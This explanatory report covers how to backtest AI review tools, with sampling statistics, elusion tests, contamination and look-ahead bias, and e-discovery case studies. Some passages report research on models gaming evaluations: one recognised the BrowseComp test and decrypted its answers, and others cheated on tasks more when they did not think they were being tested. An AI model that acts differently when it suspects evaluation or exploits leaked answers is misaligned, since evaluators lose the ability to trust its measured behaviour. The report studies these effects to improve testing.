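Recall is 90% with or without the weights, and its interval is now a more useful 83% to 94%. Precision is 92% (90 out of 98) in the sample but only 31% (180 out of 580) in the archive. The overall error rate is 3.6% in the sample and 2.1% in the archive.

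With this design, a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. Eight false alarms in 400 could reflect a true rate from 1.0% to 3.9%, so precision in the archive could be anywhere from 19% to 47%. An agency that cares about precision should also read more of the ordinary comments.

### Putting a floor under recall

The example assumed that the agency knew which comments raised objections. If it doesn't, it has to search for objections in the comments that the tool didn't flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading only the flagged items can't give any useful limit on how many relevant items the tool missed, because the flagged items would look the same even if every unflagged item were relevant.

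Their worked example has 100,000 sentences, of which a tool flags 30,000. Reviewers read 300 of the 70,000 unflagged sentences, a step lawyers call elusion sampling, and find nothing relevant. They also read 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant ones. The calculation then has three steps:

1. With 97.5% confidence, the tool missed at most 853 relevant sentences.
2. With 97.5% confidence, it found at least 4,983.
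3. With 95% confidence overall, its recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%.

The reviewers found no misses, so a simple estimate from the same readings would put recall at 100%. If even one of the 300 unflagged sentences had been relevant, the upper limit on missed sentences would have risen to 1,287 and the guaranteed minimum recall would have fallen to 79%.

These limits hold for samples of any size, unlike many formulas that become accurate only as the sample grows. They assume that reviewers recognise every relevant sentence they read. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, divide the limit on missed items by 0.8, which raises it by a quarter. Choosing more cleverly what to read cannot avoid most of the work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, even when the tool has missed nothing, the number of readings has to grow in proportion to the size of the unflagged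 pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out.

Many tools score each item, and people read the items that score above a cutoff the organisation chooses. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) warns against simply using the cutoff that achieves the desired recall in a sample, because this works on average but doesn't guarantee the target on any particular occasion. It is safer to calculate a confidence interval from the positive items in the sample and choose a cutoff that allows for the uncertainty.

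### Cases that come in groups

All the calculations so far treat cases as independent. A thousand documents from one lawsuit are not independent if the aim is to predict errors in other lawsuits. They involve the same companies and jargon, and often the same lawyer's view of what is relevant. If the tool misinterprets a project's code name, it may get every document about that project wrong.

The standard correction is the design effect:

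design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of documents from each lawsuit. The correlation ρ measures how alike the tool's results are within a lawsuit, from 0 if they are no more alike than results from different lawsuits to 1 if the tool gets all of a lawsuit's documents right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of documents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.05, which sounds small, 1,000 documents are worth very different amounts:

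| Sample | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 documents from 1 lawsuit | 50.95 | 20 |
| 100 from each of 10 lawsuits | 5.95 | 168 |
| 20 from each of 50 lawsuits | 1.95 | 513 |
| 5 from each of 200 lawsuits | 1.20 | 833 |

Reading more documents from the single lawsuit hardly helps, since the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20. The firm also can't estimate ρ from one lawsuit, because that requires comparing lawsuits. If the firm only wants the error rate for that lawsuit, the correction doesn't apply, and 1,000 randomly drawn documents count as 1,000.

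The same problem arises with several scans of one patient, many invoices from one client, or copies of a campaign letter. It also affects public tests of language models. Miller compared standard errors (a measure of a score's uncertainty) with and without an adjustment for grouped questions. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unadjusted one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about nine, so the test is as informative as roughly 1,000 independent questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

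It is therefore better to draw many lawsuits at random and take a few documents from each. A firm with only a handful of past lawsuits should be cautious even about adjusted intervals. In small simulated samples, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment still failed to give the stated coverage. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did much better.

### How many responses show every theme

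Making sure that a sample includes every important kind of case takes far fewer cases than measuring an error rate. Staff at the Department for Transport checked the tool's list of themes by reading a random sample of responses. The department built a calculator that estimates how many responses they need to read to be about 95% confident of missing no main theme.

The department simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, and recorded how often a reader would come across at least 95% of the themes. It then fitted a statistical model to the results. In its published example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and no response has more than five themes. For this example, the calculator gives 120 as the number of responses to read.

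A rough check supports this. The chance that a theme found in 5% of responses is absent from all 120 is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is no more than 15 times that, or about 3%. By the same method, 112 responses would be enough for 95% confidence of seeing every theme at least once.

The sample size depends heavily on the 5% assumption, as the department acknowledges. If each theme appeared in only 2% of responses, a sample of 120 would miss 1.3 of the 15 themes on average, and the hand calculation would give a sample size of 283. Readers also have to recognise a theme when they see it. The department therefore treats the recommended number as a starting point, and asks staff to keep reading if they are still finding themes that the tool missed.

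A sample of 120 responses is much too small to measure how well the tool assigns each theme. A theme found in 5% of responses would appear about six times, and even if the tool identified all six correctly, its true recall could be as low as 61%.

### Keeping some cases locked away

Trying many prompts on the same cases and reporting the best result makes a tool look more accurate than it is, just as picking the best of many backtests overstates a trading strategy's returns. Suppose an agency tries 20 prompts on the same 200 comments, and every prompt has a true error rate of 5%. Each should make about ten errors, but some will make fewer by luck. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will make 4.7 errors on average, so the agency will report an error rate of about 2.4%. On 200 new comments, the same prompt should make about ten errors.

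The effect is usually smaller in practice, because different prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same difficult comments. With a correlation of 0.5 between the prompts' scores, the best prompt would show an error rate of about 3%. The effect can also be larger if staff write a special instruction for each comment the tool got wrong, which could bring the measured error rate down to zero without making the tool any better on new comments. The Department for Transport hoped that the diversity of its test datasets would limit this problem. Diversity makes it harder to fit a prompt to the quirks of one dataset, but a prompt can still score best partly by luck.

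The remedy is to divide the sample before anyone starts adjusting the tool. Staff can use one part as often as they like, but they use the other, the locked test set, only once, after they have finished making changes. Related cases should stay together, so that documents from one lawsuit don't end up in both parts. It also helps if someone outside the project holds the locked answers. NIST (2026) has started a programme on this principle, the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment.

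If the tool fails the locked test, the organisation can study the errors and improve the tool, but it needs new cases for the next test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that even knowing whether a version passed reveals some information about the test set. An organisation that expects several attempts should reserve several locked sets, or it can name all its candidate versions in advance and use a stricter standard for each. Testing ten versions against the 1% limit this way takes 528 cases without an error, compared with 299 for one version.

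### Settling the rules before the test

Before opening the locked set, the organisation should write down the metric, the pass mark and how it will treat indeterminate cases. Otherwise it may be tempted to report whichever of recall, precision, F1 and accuracy looks best. The pass mark should also allow for uncertainty. If the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate has to be below 5%, a tool can make at most three errors in 200 cases, and one that makes six fails despite its 3% error rate.

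The plan should also fix the exact model version, the prompt and the settings. Even then, a language model can give different answers to the same question, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing model tests, results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. The Department for Transport averaged five runs when it tested how well its tool generated themes. In an example from Miller, where the questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, two runs reduce the variance of the score by a third and four runs by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Treating five runs on 200 cases as 1,000 cases would make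 the confidence interval too narrow.

Another way to get steadier answers is to lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, since this can change the average score and make results vary more from question to question. The organisation should test the tool at the temperature it will use in live work. Likewise, if the test takes a majority vote of five runs, the resulting error rate applies only if the tool does the same on live cases.

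## Keeping the answers out of the tool's reach

An AI tool may get an answer from its training data, a web search, or a note added to the file later, instead of working it out from the case itself. Researchers call all of these "contamination". Those in finance and forecasting have studied it most, and they call one common form "look-ahead bias", in which a model's prediction of an event draws on text written afterwards.

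### Answers in the training data

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, up to an approximate date called the training cutoff. If a judgment or a set of accounts was online before that date, the model may have learned the outcome along with the case.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, showed this with events nobody could have predicted. They gave a model transcripts of companies' investor calls from autumn 2019 and asked what risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also gave the model biographies of the candidates in very close US House elections and asked who won. Economists usually treat such elections as unpredictable, but the model was right 70–80% of the time.

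Later models have the same problem. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff. According to a summary in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o gave closing values of the S&P 500 share index to within 1% for dates in its training period, but its errors were far larger for later dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that once a model has seen an outcome, a correct "forecast" of it is as consistent with memory as with skill.

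A model can learn a case's outcome from commentary even if the case file was not in its training data. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, point out that models learn from both news stories and later articles about how share prices reacted to them. Press coverage makes exposure more likely. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, for distinctive 14-word passages from US Federal Reserve documents. For documents up to 2022, they found passages from 183 of 189 short policy statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. Newspapers quote the statements, so some passages may have reached the model only through quotations.

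Commentary can also make a comparison with human experts circular. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that people often discuss a forecasting question online for years before anyone knows the answer. A model that matches the human forecasters may be copying them. A tool for reviewing contracts could likewise copy a law firm's published note on a well-known dispute.

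### Answers found during the test

A tool that can search the web may find the outcome during the test. To prevent this, testers often limit the search to pages dated before the decision, but date filters are unreliable.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested search engines' date filters on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, the researchers collected about 100 pages through Google, using its date filter to limit results to before the question opened. A language model then graded every page for information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

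Some of the pages were old but their owners had kept updating them, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others had recent headlines in a sidebar or showed the wrong date. An omission could also be a clue. One question was whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, and the search returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025 using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A model scored 0.24 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering "50%", and 0.11 with pages that contained major clues or the answer. The researchers had picked questions for which the search had found the answer, so the effect on an ordinary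 set of questions would be smaller.

Search results can reflect later events even after pages with later information are filtered out, because today's search engine still ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

The damage from leaked answers can be slight when a test's questions are meant to be answerable by searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, had leaked into papers and blog posts. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Anthropic later flagged 11 tainted solutions in one set of results, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. Eight of the answers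 were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

If the tool won't search the web in live use, the tester can simply switch search off. Otherwise it needs several safeguards. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four:

- a date filter on the search engine
- a second model that screens the results for leaks
- date limits on other tools, such as share price data
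- a block on the sites that publish the answers

El Lahib and colleagues recommend either stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web from the right date. An organisation's own systems need the same precautions, because a tool with access to a law firm's document store can open the signed advice on the contract it is supposed to be analysing.

### Clues in the file

After a decision, people add the final letter to the case file, rename the folder "settled" or correct a figure. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a test of whether a tool would have caught the fraud could use accounts that already reflect its discovery. Earlier entries can also hint at the answer, such as a doctor's order for a test that only makes sense if the doctor already suspects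 a particular disease.

How staff choose the cases can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2025 testing a model on the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had a similar flaw. An archive of closed cases from the past three years has the same flaw if the question is whether a case will close within three years, because the answer is always "yes".

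The organisation should rebuild each file as it stood just before the decision, with the original figures and without later documents or file names that hint at the answer. It can check the result by training a simple program only on details such as file names, dates and document lengths. If the program predicts the answers well, the files still contain clues. Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy on one set of yes/no questions that another team had generated from news articles.

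Developers can also contaminate a test by tuning the tool on the test cases. A locked test set prevents this inside the organisation, but a vendor may have trained the tool on files from the same client, or someone may have copied test cases into the prompt as worked examples. Separating the files is not always enough, since the same accounting fraud can span the training years and the test years. The organisation should ask the vendor which cases it used and compare them with its test cases.

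### Comparing cases before and after the cutoff

Suppose a tool is right on 95% of 400 cases decided before its model's training cutoff, and on 85% of 100 cases decided after it. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the usual formula gives this 95% interval:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.10 ± 0.073

The true gap is therefore probably between about 3 and 17 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but memorisation is not the only other possible cause. The later cases may be harder, perhaps because the law has changed or because the organisation now settles simple disputes without opening a file. If the later cases are easier instead, the tool may score the same on both groups even though it has memorised many of the earlier answers. Sarkar and Vafa warn about both ways of misreading the scores.

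An older model can serve as a control if its training cutoff came before all 500 cases. It can't have learned any of the outcomes in training, so if it scores lower on the later cases, the cause must be the cases themselves or chance. If its score falls from 88% to 80%, the later cases are probably harder, and only about 2 points of the newer model's 10-point drop remain to be explained. If its score falls only from 84% to 83%, about 9 points remain, and memory becomes the more likely explanation.

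Even in this comparison, the margin of error on those 9 points is about ±11 points if the two models' errors are independent, so the difference could still be due to chance. With 300 later cases, the margin would be about ±7 points. The older model should also be similar to the newer one in other respects, because a weaker model may lose more points on hard cases.

Arunkumar and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they gave several models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Their controls were small models with known training cutoffs. The differences between each control's results inside and outside its training period went in both directions, and all were compatible with zero.

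The controls were more useful for showing what a model with no memory of the outcomes would score. Some controls that could not have known most of the answers reached an AUC of up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, probably because they associated certain periods with strong or weak growth. Without the controls, a score that high might have looked like evidence of memory. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a control that had to answer every question without later text.

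A comparison like this also needs the right cutoff date, and the published date is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, and it replied that it had no information about one. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, although that may have been a guess based on earlier reports. But in OLMo 2's main training text, Arunkumar and colleagues found no Federal Reserve documents from the last year before its stated cutoff. It makes sense to leave out cases from a few months on either side of the published date.

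### Asking the model what it has memorised

A more direct check is to give the model the beginning of a document and ask it to continue. If it reproduces the rest word for word, the document was almost certainly in its training data. The passage has to be distinctive, because a model may complete a standard confidentiality clause without having been trained on that contract. The Federal Reserve often repeats whole sentences, so Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text only for passages that no earlier Federal Reserve document contained.

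A model that can't continue the text may still have memorised it or know the outcome. It might reproduce the passage in response to a different prompt, or it might have learned the outcome from a news story without seeing the document. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat the memorised material they find as a minimum of what the model has memorised.

The tester can also ask for the outcome without providing the case. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave a model a company and a date, but no news, and asked whether the share price rose or fell the next day. They measured how likely the model was to recall the outcome by adding the probabilities it gave to "up" and "down", as opposed to not knowing. They then tested whether the model's forecasts from headlines were better when this total was higher.

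The slides for the study, now titled *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, list 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. Another researcher's slides on the study, *Discussion*, report that the link between forecast and outcome became about 32% stronger for each standard-deviation increase in the recall measure. After the training cutoff, recall made no significant difference. This makes memory a more convincing explanation than well-known companies being easier to predict, because in that case recall should still have made a difference after the cutoff.

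An organisation can run a simple version of this check by giving the tool only the names and date of each case and asking for the outcome. If the tool's accuracy on full files is much higher for the cases it got right this way than for the others, memory may be inflating the score, although famous cases may also be easier.

Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model gives to a document's words to guess whether the document was in its training data. A common score, Min-K%, looks at the 20% of words that the model rates least likely. If even those are fairly probable, the model has supposedly been trained on the text. Arunkumar and colleagues compared this score with their search of OLMo 2's training text. The score separated statements from minutes well (AUC 0.83), but among documents of the same type and year it barely separated those in the training text from the rest (0.54).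 It mostly reflected the style and period of the writing. They cite earlier research that found the same flaw behind other reported successes. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model was trained on an old contract, and many commercial tools don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate it.

### Changing names and facts

Testers can also replace the names, dates and places in the cases with invented ones. If the tool's score then falls, the tool may have been recognising the originals. A stricter check is to change a fact that decides the answer, such as moving the renewal date in a published contract from March to September. If the tool still answers "March", it is using something other than the text it was given.

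Both checks depend on careful editing. A score may fall because the edited case is inconsistent or has lost useful context. It may also stay high because the model still recognises the case. After Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from extracts of investor calls, a model still named the company 70% of the time. With the dates removed, its guesses at the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year.

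Removing names can improve a result. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glasserman and Lin, which tested a trading strategy based on GPT's reading of headlines. In the period covered by the model's training data, the strategy did better when company names were removed. The model's general associations with the companies had apparently hurt its reading of the headlines more than any memory of the outcomes had helped. A score that stays the same after names are removed therefore doesn't rule out contamination, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

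### Choosing cases the model cannot know

Preventing contamination is easier than detecting it, and the most reliable way to prevent it is to test on cases decided after the model's training ended. Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing a buffer of a few months after the published cutoff, or using the model's release date, since most providers don't change the model itself after release. The provider can still add newer facts to the model's standing instructions. For example, the instructions in Anthropic's chat service reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The relevant date for each case is when the answer became public, which may be earlier than the formal decision.

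The main drawback of recent cases is that there are few of them. Some also have no outcome yet, and those that finish quickly may be unusually simple. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes forecasting tests that avoid contamination by using questions about events whose results nobody knows yet. An organisation that tested a tool this way would in effect be doing a parallel run, with the same delay and cost.

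Private files are the best source for most organisations, because they can include years of cases that were never online. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that a researcher who can't inspect a model's training data needs some guarantee about it before trusting the model's average score. That guarantee is fairly strong for a hospital's internal records. It is weaker for a contract dispute that was reported in newspapers, or for files that staff have pasted into a chatbot whose provider trains on conversations.

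Anonymising published cases is a weaker substitute. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that language models could often identify people in anonymised Wikipedia pages, but even the best models struggled with Swiss court decisions. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still described the risk for well-anonymised Swiss cases as low, but said it could grow. Models have improved a great deal since the 2023 experiments. A model might also recall how a dispute ended even if it can't name the people involved, so an organisation should check for recall of the outcome as well.

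Another option is to use a model trained only on text from before a certain date. Arunkumar and colleagues used two families of such models. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, and *DatedGPT* (2026) has twelve versions, for 2013 to 2024. Versions within a family have the same size and design, which makes them good controls. In a test that Arunkumar and colleagues cite, DatedGPT versions had an advantage in predicting share returns if their training covered the period being predicted. But these models have only about 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models. A hospital or law firm can therefore learn little from their scores about a commercial tool it is thinking of buying.

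Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is much less reliable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Arunkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models and 470 forecasting questions and reports that the instruction left a 52% gap between simulated and real ignorance. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes more elaborate prompts that make the model first state its supposed cutoff or list relevant facts with their years. These may reduce leaks, but the knowledge is still in the model, so they can't replace clean cases.

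Contamination does not always make much practical difference. When Arunkumar and colleagues used models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to estimate US economic growth, models that could have memorised the outcomes were between 0.9% less accurate and 3.4% more accurate than the control. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more, so it may have missed a small benefit from memorisation. An organisation that finds signs of memorised answers should repeat the test on cases the tool cannot have memorised before rejecting it.

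### Model upgrades use up test cases

New models usually have later training cutoffs, so published cases that were clean for the old model may not be clean for the new one. Suppose an agency publishes 40 suitable decisions a month. When a provider releases a model with a six-month-old cutoff, the agency has 240 later cases, or 120 if it leaves a three-month buffer after the cutoff. That is too few to show that the error rate is below 1%, which takes 299 cases even with no errors. If the next model's cutoff is eight months later, all 240 cases will fall inside its training period. Paleka and colleagues add that the time between cutoff and release has been getting shorter, which leaves fewer clean cases on release day.

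Private cases stay useful for testing longer than public ones, provided the organisation keeps them private. Running a test through an online service gives the provider a copy of the files, so the contract should forbid the provider from training on them. The organisation shouldn't publish the cases with their answers either.

After an upgrade, the new version's training data may include the outcomes of cases decided between the two versions' cutoffs, while the old version's can't. An organisation can therefore make the comparison with a control described above by running both versions on those cases and on cases decided after both cutoffs. It has to run the old version before the provider withdraws it.

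### Models that suspect a test

Even if a model can't reach the answers, it may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) examines this problem. In one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

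Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models tasks with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but hardly affected the previous version. Peralice calls the result very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models handled warnings and restrictions less well in tests than in comparable live work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

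These experiments test whether a model follows rules, while a backtest on contracts or public comments mostly measures whether it reads the documents correctly. A model can't tell which clause is unlawful just because it suspects a test, so the 96% figure is no reason to dismiss an ordinary backtest. The suspicion matters more when a tool can take shortcuts, such as reading only part of a 300-page file, because it may be more thorough if it thinks it is being checked. Testers should therefore use the same instructions and file formats as in live work, and leave out any mention of a test or its purpose. If the tool does clearly worse in a parallel run on similar cases, testers should investigate, among other things, whether it behaved differently in the backtest.

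## Running the test in law

Lawyers have been testing software on documents with known answers for well over a decade. During discovery in US civil cases, each side must hand over documents that the other side has requested and that bear on the dispute. A document that falls within a request is called "responsive". Large cases can involve millions of emails, so in the 2010s law firms turned to technology-assisted review (TAR), in which people label some documents and a program learns from the labels how to rank the rest. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, recalls approving the method as a judge in 2012, in the first ruling to do so.

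Generative AI tools work from written instructions instead of labelled examples. A lawyer describes what makes a document responsive, and the tool labels each document and usually explains why. This task suits a backtest because the set of documents is fixed, each document is either responsive or not, and law firms have closed cases in which lawyers have already labelled every document.

### The elusion test

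The documents a tool selects are easy to check, but the ones it misses are scattered through a much larger pile that nobody plans to read. To estimate how many it missed, lawyers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Review validation statistics*, a help page from Relativity, a leading maker of review software, describes the result as the "error rate of the discard pile".

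Suppose a tool goes through 100,000 documents from a closed case and selects 12,000. Lawyers check a sample of these and find that 80% are responsive, so the tool has found about 9,600 responsive documents. They then read 1,500 of the 88,000 discarded documents and find 15 responsive ones, an elusion rate of 1%. Recall follows in three steps:

1. The tool missed about 1% of 88,000 documents, or 880.
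2. The collection therefore contains about 9,600 + 880 = 10,480 responsive documents.
3. Recall is about 9,600 / 10,480, or 92%.

The recall estimate is imprecise because it rests on only fifteen documents. The 95% Wilson interval for the elusion rate is 0.6% to 1.6%, which implies about 530 to 1,450 missed documents and a recall between 87% and 95%. The precision figure is also an estimate, but if it came from a sample of 500, its uncertainty would move the recall estimate by less than half a percentage point either way.

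Now suppose the tool had found only 880 responsive documents, with the same 88,000 documents in the discard pile and the same 15 responsive ones in the sample. The elusion rate would still be 1%, but recall would be 880 / (880 + 880), or 50%. In a collection where 1% of documents are responsive, a tool that selected nothing would also have an elusion rate of 1%. A vendor who quotes a low elusion rate should therefore also give the number of responsive documents found and the size of the discard pile.

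*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives one reason the test is popular: when responsive documents are rare, estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection takes far more reading.

### Documents that reviewers wrongly rejected

In a common form of TAR called active learning, the program shows human reviewers the documents most likely to be responsive, learns from each decision, and continues until few responsive ones turn up. The firm then hands over only the documents the reviewers accepted. The rest include documents that a reviewer read and rejected and documents that nobody read. An elusion test usually samples only the unread ones.

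ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the e-discovery consultant Douglas Forrest, uses an invented case of five million documents to show how much this can matter.

| | Accepted by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

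An elusion test alone assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct and gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives a recall of 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

Large gaps between the two methods' recall estimates occur in practice, although reviewers would have to be unusually careless to be wrong about 40% of the documents they reject. Forrest cites a 2024 study of older TAR tools by Maura Grossman, Gordon Cormack and three colleagues, which compared the two methods on a real review of 169,000 documents. In one instance, estimated recall was 94% with the elusion method and 65% with the fuller method. In another, the figures were 91% and 55%.

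Some judges now require the fuller method. According to Forrest, courts in two large US cases, over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and the price of insulin, rejected defendants' plans to sample only the unread documents and ordered samples from all three groups. Forrest has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, so he is not neutral, but his involvement doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Forrest also warns that people checking a sample may be biased if they know that every document in it was originally rejected. The remedy is to use the blind reference described earlier, mixing the three samples together without telling the checkers which pile each document came from.

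If an AI tool makes the final decision, no human reviewers reject further documents, so a sample drawn from everything the tool discarded covers all of its misses. The sample doesn't cover documents removed before the tool ran. Firms often use search terms to narrow a collection first. Forrest calculates that if the terms catch 50% of the responsive documents and the tool finds 70% of those, the whole process finds only 35%.

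### A backtest on a closed investigation

Early results for generative tools in this field were promising. *Beyond the Bar* (2024) tested GPT-4 on a live case and reported 96% recall and 60% precision. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues then ran something close to a textbook backtest in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026). They work at Redgrave LLP, a US law firm that specialises in e-discovery, and they used documents that lawyers had already labelled for a client's response to a regulator's subpoena.

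The tool was Relativity's aiR for Review. Redgrave's lawyers turned the original reviewers' instructions into a prompt and adjusted it twice after trials on sets of 50 documents, mainly because the tool relied too heavily on certain industry terms. They then ran the tool on 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files. To produce the reference answers, two lawyers who had led the original review reviewed all 1,600 again and judged 559 responsive.

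The tool labelled 368 documents "borderline", and the results depend heavily on what happens to those.

| Borderline documents treated as | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Not responsive | 83.9% (469 of 559) | 84.7% (469 of 554) |
| Responsive | 96.2% (538 of 559) | 58.4% (538 of 922) |

In their published article, Keeling and colleagues report recall of 83.9% and compare it with the 70–75% that lawyers commonly accept for TAR. This replaces the 89% they gave in an excerpt released before publication, a figure that still circulates.

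The files were private, so the model was unlikely to have learned the answers in training, and the lawyers re-read every document, not only those where the tool and the old labels disagreed. But they divided the 1,600 documents between them, so each had only one reader. They were told not to defer to the tool's predictions or the earlier labels, which is a weaker safeguard than not seeing them. The team had also excluded about 6% of the documents because they had no readable text, too little or too much. An organisation that must handle such documents in live use needs a separate error rate for them.

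The tool did less well at issue coding, sorting documents by the specific topics in the subpoena. One topic covered only the year 2023. The tool flagged 93 documents, including all 17 relevant ones, but it didn't have access to the dates stored outside the text and so included other years. On another topic it flagged 64 documents correctly and 36 incorrectly and missed eight, a precision of 64% and a recall of 89%. (The article's table swaps these two percentages.) These scores are probably somewhat too high, because for issue coding the lawyers re-examined only the documents where the tool and the original reviewers disagreed.

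The tool failed on a set of internal workpapers. The software lost ticked boxes when it extracted the text, and cover pages that explained a document became separate files. The team gave up on these papers after trying 50. An average score for the whole archive would have hidden this failure, so a firm should draw separate samples for file types that lose information when converted to plain text.

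The error rates are now mostly of historical interest because aiR ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o during the test, which is several generations behind current models. The limits on the information the tool received may last longer, since even a better model can't use a date that isn't in its input.

### Generative AI against a review team

Redgrave's second study, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* (June 2026), compared aiR with human reviewers on 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence of complying with, breaking or recklessly disregarding US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a mention of opioid sales was not enough. One lawyer wrote the prompt for aiR, while 24 contract reviewers worked through documents in the order set by Relativity's active learning tool. A subject-matter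 expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's output and found 73 responsive ones.

The elusion rates and hours in the table below come from Keeling's *Results Are In*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman's (2026) reanalysis of the study's data.

| | aiR | Active learning with reviewers |
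|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (78–94%) | 64.4% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (23–35%) | 39.2% (30–48%) |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The elusion rates are almost equally low, although one process missed an eighth of the responsive documents and the other missed more than a third. The active learning tool's own elusion test was even more misleading. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the test showed the process catching 100% of the responsive material, because the missing documents were in the pile that reviewers had rejected.

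The low precision is less alarming than it looks next to the earlier study's 58%, which also counted borderline documents as responsive, because only 7.3% of the documents here were responsive, against 35% in that study's sample. If 7.3% of the earlier study's documents had been responsive, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of only 17%.

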